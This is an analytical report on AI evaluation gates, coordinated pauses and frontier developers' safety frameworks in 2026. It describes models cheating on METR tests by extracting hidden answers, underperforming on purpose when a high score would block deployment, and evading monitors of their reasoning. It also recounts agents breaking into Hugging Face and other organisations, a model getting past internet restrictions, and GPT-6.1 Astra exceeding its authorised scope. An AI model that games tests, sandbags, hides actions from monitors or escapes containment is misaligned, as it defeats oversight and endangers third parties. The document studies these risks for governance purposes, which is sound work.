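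Raising the danger threshold stops fewer safe models but lets more of the dangerous ones through. The table below illustrates this trade-off with invented figures. It assumes that a model's measured score varies around its true ability in a bell curve, and that dangerous models score three standard deviations higher than safe ones on average. Any test on which the scores of safe and dangerous models overlap has the same trade-off.

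| False-alarm rate per test | Chance of at least one false pause in 120 tests | Chance that a test misses a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.8% | 9% |
| 2% | 91% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 45% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 54% |

In the last row, false pauses are fairly rare, but the test misses more than half of the dangerous models. Which row is best depends on how bad a miss would be compared with an unnecessary pause, and people will disagree about that. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about deciding which companies to audit, since people differ on whether it is worse to audit a company needlessly or to let a dangerous one escape scrutiny.

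Retesting works better than raising the threshold. If rivals pause only when a model fails two independent tests, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, the chance of a false coordinated pause falls to about 5% a year, but the chance of missing a dangerous model rises to 31%. With a threshold high enough to achieve a similar reduction, developers would miss well over half of dangerous models. The developer whose model failed could pause after the first test, while its rivals waited for the second.

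This works only if the second test is independent. If both tests rest on the same mistaken assumption about what attackers need, the second will repeat the error. Having a different auditor run a different test would help, and would also make it harder to cause a pause on purpose. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading developer might fake a failure to hold its competitors back, or that a lagging company might want a pause to catch up.

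False alarms also make people less likely to believe later warnings. If one of the 120 tests involved a truly dangerous model and the false-alarm rate were 2%, the tests would produce on average 2.4 false alarms and 0.8 real ones, so only about a quarter of the failures would be real. Alaga and Schuett compare this to the boy who cried wolf, and Gekker and colleagues expect evaluators who use overly strict tests to lose the trust they need when a real danger appears.

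### One model with three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

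If there had been a gate at 24 hours, the decision would have depended on how METR treated these attempts and on the burden of proof.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon (95% interval) | Gate uses the best estimate | Pause only if shown to be over 24 hours | Pause unless testers can rule out 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Continue | Continue | Pause |
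| Leave out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Pause | Continue | Pause |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Pause | Unclear, as the tests are unreliable at this length | Pause |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. But the right method may depend on which danger the gate is for. A model that breaks into its own test has shown some of the skills needed for a cyberattack, so it would be odd to treat the break-in as evidence of weakness. The break-in is much poorer evidence that the model can do useful research.

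METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of existing models. This judgement seems sensible, but METR could not have reached it by applying a numerical gate. It also relied partly on results from the company whose model was being tested. Rivals might be unwilling to stop, or to let a competitor continue, on that basis.

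Many of the test tasks were also too short. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, so they could not distinguish a model that can do a day's work from one that can do a month's. In November, METR added much longer tasks, and Faisal reports that the best models could manage tasks of about a working week. Going from eight hours to a 40-hour week takes 2.3 doublings, or just over eight months at one doubling every 3.6 months, so a gate based on time horizons would constantly need new tasks.

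The November update also included work where success is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

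Critics think the published horizons already exaggerate what models can do. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that testers favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. OpenAI's figures partly support him. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On these tasks, the 50% horizon would be a few hours at most, far below a working week.

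If Naam is right, a gate at 24 hours on METR's tasks would stop models that are still well short of doing a day's research alone. Whether that is too early depends on the harm the gate is meant to prevent. METR's tests may be a better guide to hacking than to research, because breaking into a computer system, like METR's tasks, has a clear sign of success.

### Models that recognise a test and developers who train for it

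A gate relies on a model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that models were increasingly able to recognise when they were being evaluated. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the share of runs in which o3's written reasoning showed awareness of an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stage of training, before any safety training.

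The figure stayed at zero on capability tests, which matter most for a gate. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers also tracked reasoning about graders, monitors and rewards more broadly, and it became more common in both kinds of test.

One of their experiments was very similar to an evaluation gate. The model had to answer questions after learning that a score above a certain level would block its deployment. Several measures of awareness rose during training in this version, but not when a score below that level would block deployment. The rate of misaligned behavior, here underperforming on purpose, was 1.7% before safety training and 10.8% in the released model. Testers could probably spot a model that does this occasionally, but if a model did it in every run, its low scores would look like a lack of ability.

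The problem persists in later models. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's November 2026 safety documentation, which reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Reading a model's reasoning has been one of the main ways to check whether it held back on a test. In 2025, METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to have underperformed deliberately. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR describes both as advances but expects that extending them to more capable models will take considerable work.

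The method works only while models write down what they are doing. OpenAI warns that training a model not to reason about tests may teach it to hide that reasoning instead. In an experiment where models could falsify records, reasoning about tests fell from 55% of runs to 3% between the earlier training stage and release, and misbehavior fell from 95% to under 1%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had improved or had stopped writing its reasoning down. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehavior was easy to see, and said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less.

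Another approach is to rely less on the score. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) observes that if a model can deliberately underperform, every claim about its abilities contains an error that nobody can measure. The safety case it examines addresses this with checks on the code an AI agent produces and physical safeguards that work regardless of how capable the agent is. These measures would limit the damage if a model wrongly passed a test, but rival developers could not use them to decide when to stop.

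Developers can also make a test useless by training for it, even by accident. A test task may end up in the training data, or a company may turn each failure into a new training exercise. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping parts of the test secret and using long evaluations in which people take part at several stages, because such evaluations are harder to train for.

But secrecy makes it harder for a rival to accept the result. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers make faster progress. A coordinated pause based on such a study would require companies to give up revenue because of evidence they could not see. A mutual auditor could examine the evidence for them, but they would have to trust the auditor almost completely.

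### Triggers that do not depend on capability tests

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is much easier to measure than danger, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, the EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, while a US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Crossing either threshold brings extra duties but does not stop the model.

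Compute can be a poor guide to what a model can do. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-training compute as a proxy that went wrong, and point out that a model trained on specialised data may be dangerous in one area despite low general scores. Algorithms also improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²² in five years, and a fixed compute limit would miss it by a wide margin.

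Incidents happen in the real world, so they don't raise the question of whether a test is realistic. They can also reveal dangers that no tester thought of, and incidents that OpenAI shared with METR informed METR's view of GPT-5.6 Sol. But waiting for an incident means accepting some harm first. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries learned much of their safety practice from accidents, whereas some harms from AI could be irreversible or global. An incident may also result from weak security or careless use, in which case stopping other companies' models might achieve little.

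A fixed waiting period, such as six months between training and release, would need no danger threshold. Developers could not avoid it by training for a test, and outsiders would have time to examine each model. But like the moratorium proposed in 2023, it would delay harmless models and could end before anyone had fixed the problem. It might therefore work better alongside a gate than in place of one, since it would give testers time for proper elicitation.

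### The case for a standing limit

Some researchers think it is a mistake to wait for a test result. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a limit that would apply whatever the tests showed. They want to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades.

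Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the agreement would ban a new run on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

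Scher and colleagues argue that it is better to stop too early than too late, mainly because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous. They also think stopping becomes much harder once a dangerous model exists, because governments would then have to control everyone who could run the model, as well as everyone who might train another. If the model could do AI research, it might find more efficient training methods that made limits on hardware less effective. The number of AI chips would also keep growing, making them harder to track.

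Better algorithms would make a compute limit less effective, so the agreement would also restrict research that advances general AI. Scher and colleagues use the threefold yearly improvement described above, and add that progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

They acknowledge major drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, damage to industry and financial markets, and new powers that governments could abuse. They also accept that there is no political will for such an agreement yet, and suggest building up to it in stages. The limit would end only under demanding conditions, which might include years of success in alignment research and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence.

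Supporters of a gate can reply that it costs far less than a standing limit if models turn out to be safe. Suppose a standing limit costs society C each year. A gate that pauses work for a quarter of the year, roughly the result of the false alarms calculated earlier, costs C/4 and so saves 3C/4. But it will sometimes miss a dangerous model. If the chance of such a model appearing in a given year is 10% and the test misses 17% of them, the gate leaves a 1.7% chance of harm that year. Assuming the standing limit would have prevented that harm, the gate is the better choice unless the harm would be more than about 44 times C.

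If the worst outcome were a serious but limited disaster, the gate might well be the better choice. But Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned with human extinction, and no plausible value of C would make a 1.7% yearly chance of that acceptable. Someone who expects models to remain safe for many years would replace the 10% with a much lower estimate and reach the opposite conclusion. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely and how severe the worst outcomes are, and better tests would settle only part of it.

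Better tests would not help either if the first dangerous model were too dangerous to contain. Alaga and Schuett accept that stopping a training run might not be enough in some cases. A gate would have to stop such a model at an early-warning level, before it acquired the dangerous ability.

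## Gates in the developers' own safety frameworks

Several developers have already published their own evaluation gates in safety frameworks, which are policies for handling severe risks as models become more capable. METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic released the first version of its framework that September. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025 and note that most efforts of this kind are still voluntary.

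In a safety framework, a developer names a dangerous level of capability, describes the safeguards needed at that level, and ideally explains what it will do if they are not ready. Suppose a developer decides that a model able to help a science graduate make a biological weapon needs filters on dangerous questions and strong protection against theft. If the model reaches that level in March and the filters will not be ready until June, a developer following a strict framework would not release the model until June. Training could continue without the filters, which matter only once the model has users, but it may have to stop if the protection against theft is missing, because thieves could take the weights during training.

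Under a safety framework, a developer that prepared its safeguards in time can continue without pausing when its model crosses a danger threshold, whereas Alaga and Schuett's scheme always requires a pause.

### What three developers have promised

OpenAI rewrote its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says a model has High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and Critical capability if it could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI may release a High model only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so it can keep training the model while it works on them. A Critical model also needs adequate safeguards "during development". A group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

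One critic noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. A gate like that is hard to apply because nobody can check whether the safeguards are in place until someone has defined them. The gap became urgent in 2026, when OpenAI designated Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level, based on its cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI set out the safeguards it required in *Path to Astra*.

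By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework again, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a more general gate. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before public release. The first review adds the check before internal use that Shevlane and colleagues had worried was missing, although OpenAI still makes the decision itself.

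The gate in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) mostly applies to release. The framework defines "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, and sets an alert threshold below each one, much like the early-warning levels described above. When a model reaches a critical level for a capability that somebody could misuse, Google DeepMind will release it only after an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. This condition applies "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For models that can speed up AI research, it also covers high-risk uses inside the company, but not further development.

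Google DeepMind sets one condition for further development, adequate security against theft, so poor security could in principle stop a training run. But the company has a lot of discretion, because it can either use the recommended level of security or "otherwise assess" that its security is enough. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement overall but finds that its governance section is thin and that the company still relies on its own judgement.

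Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, makes the most explicit promises to halt. They cover training as well as release, but they depend on what Anthropic's competitors are doing and apply only to a "highly capable" model. Anthropic defines this as one that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or that comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly caused in part by automated research.

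| Situation once Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay as needed until it can |
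| At least one such competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |
| Too little evidence about competitors | To use its best judgement |

The situation in the third row seems the most likely, because several companies are close together at the frontier and a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from its promise. The policy also requires Anthropic to delay only if the evidence about its competitors is clear or strong, so when the evidence is uncertain, Anthropic decides.

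The definition of "highly capable" is also narrow. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but could not automate AI research, would not trigger either promise to delay. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against that danger. Whether the promises apply at all depends on the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, which Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

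### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's original, much simpler policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 text, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its safety procedures. That passage made no exception for what rivals were doing.

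For two years Anthropic kept this promise but loosened the testing rules around it. The first version set fixed tests on a three-month schedule, with a safety buffer meant to show that a model would still be well short of the danger threshold even if training were scaled up sixfold. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced the fixed tests with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from the threshold. It also extended the interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic did not think the science was good enough to support a precise figure. In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached that level.

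Anthropic had decent reasons for some of these changes, but each one left more to the company's judgement. It found, for example, that the three-month schedule led teams to prioritise frequent testing over good testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the central promise, describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

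Version 3.0 dropped it in February 2026. Anthropic's main reason was that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

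*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), mentions another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The incentive was probably real. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

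But this argument is at least as good a reason to take the decision away from the developer as to remove the pause. The same incentive would be much stronger in a coordinated pause, where a failed test stops the whole industry. It is one of the best reasons to have an outside auditor decide who has failed.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the day of its release. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that the company was "binding [itself] to the mast", and said Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

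A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the post understates the change. The critic read Anthropic's old policy as clearly unconditional and called the move to a conditional one "massive". The critic also argued that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on other companies all along, it could have written that.

Karnofsky is right that the old promise could always be revoked, but the critic has the stronger argument about how much changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, unless it publicly rewrote its rules. Doing so would have been embarrassing and would have given staff and outsiders something definite to object to. Under the new policy, it can continue unless the evidence shows that it has a significant lead or that its competitors are all being careful.

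After readers asked whether the new policy prevents Anthropic from pausing, the company clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Anthropic did pause the general release of new frontier models in November 2026, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But a freedom to pause is much less useful to rivals and the public than a promise to do so, because they cannot plan around a pause that may not happen.

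### How twelve frameworks scored

Anthropic's competitors had not promised much more. In their December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues also scored the twelve developers on their commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short. Four scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less.

To produce these scores, Stelling and colleagues compared each framework with 65 weighted criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They scored each of the 780 combinations of developer and criterion, quoting the relevant passages and explaining their reasoning. Their benchmark for halting is the paired threshold described earlier, with a pause that lasts until the developer's safeguards reach the required level. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as a pause, and it was often unclear who had the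 final say.

Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best commitment from any company on each criterion would have scored 54%, so every developer could have raised its score by at least 20 percentage points by adopting the others' best commitments.

These percentages measure how closely a text matches the benchmark, not how likely a developer is to pause. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, and they accept that the scoring involved subjective judgement. The benchmark came from earlier work led by one of them, and a developer might argue that standards from nuclear power are premature for such a young field. But the low scores on halting don't depend much on these limitations, because a company that writes that it "may consider" a pause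 has not committed to one by any standard.

Some of the scores are now out of date. Anthropic was scored on a text that still contained the pledge to pause, so its score for halting would probably be lower today. Google DeepMind has also replaced the version current at the time, although the new one still does not require the safeguards against misuse for further development. OpenAI's score has stayed current longer, since the company was still applying its 2025 framework when it classified Astra in September 2026.

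### Clauses that let a rival's laxity spread

Stelling and colleagues also found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Under Google DeepMind's framework, for example, the company may consider which models are already available when deciding whether a release is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Security can also count as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer used that test, they could all pass with poor security by matching each other.

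OpenAI made a similar reservation in 2025, saying it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). Anthropic allows itself to justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' systems already pose the same danger. If it does so, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

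The reasoning behind these clauses is partly sound. Suppose an attacker can try two equally capable models. A careless company's safeguards fail 30% of the time, and a careful company's fail 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one model helps the attacker is

1 − 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 34%.

If the careful company loosens its safeguards until they fail 20% of the time, the chance rises to 44%. Without the careless company's model, the same change would have raised the chance from 5% to 20%. Loosening therefore still adds harm when a careless rival is already on the market, but less than it would without one.

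The larger problem is that the added risk can persist. If the careless company later improves its safeguards so that they fail only 5% of the time, the attacker still has a 24% chance of getting help, because the other company's safeguards remain weak. The chance would be about 10% if both companies were strict. The careless company also has less reason to improve, because it can now point to the other's weak safeguards to excuse its own. A developer could limit the damage by promising always to stay somewhat safer than its rivals, but its standard would still fall when theirs did. If the careless company has published its model's weights, nobody can withdraw the model, so rivals can cite it indefinitely to justify weaker safeguards.

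Coordinated pausing and competitor clauses are opposite responses to a dangerous model at one company. In the earlier example of three developers, if A's model turns out to be dangerous, Alaga and Schuett want B and C to stop work on similar models. Under a competitor clause, if A releases that model with poor safeguards, B and C may release theirs with weaker safeguards than they had planned. If A holds its model back, competitor clauses don't require B or C to do anything.

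Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead has a related weakness, because the obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it paused while four months ahead of less careful companies, the obligation would end within about four months, even if its safeguards needed a year.

Clauses about competitors can also raise standards. Anthropic promises a significant effort to adopt a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost, but says it will not necessarily delay a model for this purpose. A rival's progress can, however, end a delay.

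### What a framework would need to join a coordinated pause

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both say that safety depends on the whole industry. Google DeepMind describes its recommended security levels as "of limited social utility" unless the entire field adopts them. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether their arguments are good enough. This is close to the legal version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but neither company's framework contains the clauses that would make it part of such a scheme.

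The most important addition would be a promise from each developer to stop work on its own similar models, including training, when an agreed body reports a failed test at another company. Work could restart only when that body allows it. This promise would replace the competitor clauses, since a developer could hardly be required to stop because of a rival's dangerous model and also be allowed to relax its safeguards because of it. The frameworks would also need a shared definition of "similar". OpenAI's High and Critical levels do not match Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, so a model could fail under one company's framework and pass under the other's.

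A coordinated pause would also require developers to pass on warnings quickly. Google DeepMind "aims" to tell governments when a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but says only that it "may also consider" telling other organisations. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It has 30 days to publish an analysis if it finds that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. The analysis is useful to the public, but a rival could finish a training run or launch a product in a month. Developers would need to send private warnings within days, and the frameworks would have to name the people who send and receive them.

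Someone outside the company would have to decide whether a model has failed. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on risk, and OpenAI leaves the decision to its leadership. Anthropic requires an outside review only when a report on a highly capable model omits important information, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewers may publish their disagreement, but they cannot stop the model.

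Finally, a developer would have to give up some of its freedom to change the rules. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, including five times in the first seven months of 2026. The board can approve a new version after consulting the Trust, and the company does not have to publish it before the day it takes effect. A rival that had stopped training because it relied on Anthropic's promise could therefore learn that the promise had been withdrawn only on the day the change took effect. Such a promise would be much safer to rely on if the developer had to give several months' notice of changes and finish any pause already under way under the old rules.

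## Pauses that developers made in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for safety reasons in 2026, which provides some evidence of what developers do when an evaluation gate blocks further work. None of these pauses was part of a coordinated scheme, but several resembled the early steps of Alaga and Schuett's proposal.

| When | Developer | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | Who learned of it | What ended it |
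|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | OpenAI | Breach of Hugging Face | Runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Work without those tools | The public heard of the breach on 21 July | OpenAI cleared workloads one at a time |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | Astra work that met them | The public, the same day | OpenAI moved workloads to more secure environments |
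| Two weeks, over by 18 August | OpenAI | The breach and the evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | The public, on 18 August | OpenAI tightened security and monitoring |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | The breach and the evidence about Astra | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs | The public, on 18 August | OpenAI's own decision |
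| Several weeks in summer | Anthropic | Followed break-ins at three organisations during tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and external cyber evaluations | Lower-risk environments | The public, on 31 August | Anthropic's own decision |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | A research model gained limited internet access | Tool-using work with the most capable models | Work with less capable models, security tests | The public, by 25 September | OpenAI's own attack tests and repairs |
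| 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its authority in internal tests | Its planned October release | GPT-6 Astra stayed available | The public, through the press | No restart; GPT-6.2 Astra followed |
| November to January at the earliest | Anthropic | Precaution | Pre-training of the next model, general release of some frontier models | Smaller-scale research | The public, on 30 November | Anthropic must be satisfied with its progress on safety |

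Meta also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a computing service it used for training, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports, and it announced the breach the next day. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately whether each workload could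 restart.

Alaga and Schuett would halt all training of a failed model and of similar ones. OpenAI instead stopped particular uses of its models, so a training run that needed no tools could continue. This seems reasonable after a breach, since weak containment was part of the problem, and it is much less disruptive than halting everything. But it works only if the developer can tell which uses are dangerous. Before the breach, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and had not covered all training with tools.

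On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The evidence was preliminary, so OpenAI in effect followed the stricter burden of proof, under which a developer pauses unless testers can rule out danger. However, it paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. On 18 August, many of these workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with priority given to safety and alignment work.

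OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to study how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. According to *Path to Astra*, the hold on the largest run lasted until 28 August. OpenAI said in its policy newsletter that it had not paused all research, training or customer products.

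The cause of the two-week pause is not entirely clear. In August, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the breach and the evidence about Astra. In September, it cited the pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but mentioned only the breach. In a coordinated scheme, rivals would need to know the cause. If it was Astra's abilities, developers with similar models should stop too. If it was weak security, they should check their own security first and might not need to stop.

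The new monitoring system also includes a small gate. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If a critical security boundary seems to be at risk, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The burden of proof is again on those who want to continue. Stopping an agent could still take an hour, which is a long time given how quickly agents work.

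Monitoring may also slow OpenAI down more than its pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. With a fixed supply of computing power, that would reduce the monitored work to about 83% (1/1.2) of what it could otherwise be. If this affected all of OpenAI's research equally, the company would lose the equivalent of about 61 days a year, compared with 25 days for the two-week pause and the September pause combined. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI does not monitor everything in this way and the overhead varies between workloads.

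### The release of a Critical model

OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations would get access first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would give the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers.

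OpenAI's framework allows a developer to release a Critical model if it has adequate safeguards both during development and for release. Astra's release began 27 days after the public warning about it.

The requirement for safeguards during development is harder to reconcile with what happened. OpenAI defined its stronger isolation rules only after the July breach, and by 7 August Astra was already showing signs of Critical ability. OpenAI had therefore probably trained Astra for some time without the protection it later considered necessary. To prevent this, it would have needed an early-warning level low enough to trigger the new rules before Astra approached Critical.

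The safeguards on the public version depend heavily on refusals, so the public is safe only as long as nobody finds a way around them or steals the weights. OpenAI also wrote the requirements and made the release decision itself. Under the mutual auditor version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the auditor would have decided when Astra was safe enough, and rivals with similar models would also have had to wait for the auditor's permission.

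### The September pause and how it ended

OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, 23 days after it lifted the hold on its largest run, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It stopped the affected training run and then, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades that followed the Hugging Face breach had been insufficient.

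OpenAI ended this second pause on 1 October but did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

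Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. It also improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. OpenAI concluded only that it had not found a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit without its monitors detecting them. Agents might still have been able to use a difficult route, or one where the monitors would detect them.

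These attacks gave OpenAI a better reason to restart than the passage of time, but it was still judging its own work. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, reported several more weaknesses from their pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

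The delay in announcing the restart would be a serious problem in a coordinated pause. If a rival had stopped work on 25 September, when news of OpenAI's pause was public, and waited for OpenAI to announce its restart, the rival would have lost 28 days, compared with 11 for OpenAI, whose model had caused the problem. A private message would have prevented this, but none of the developers' frameworks requires one.

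### GPT-6.1 Astra

During the September pause, OpenAI also abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests.

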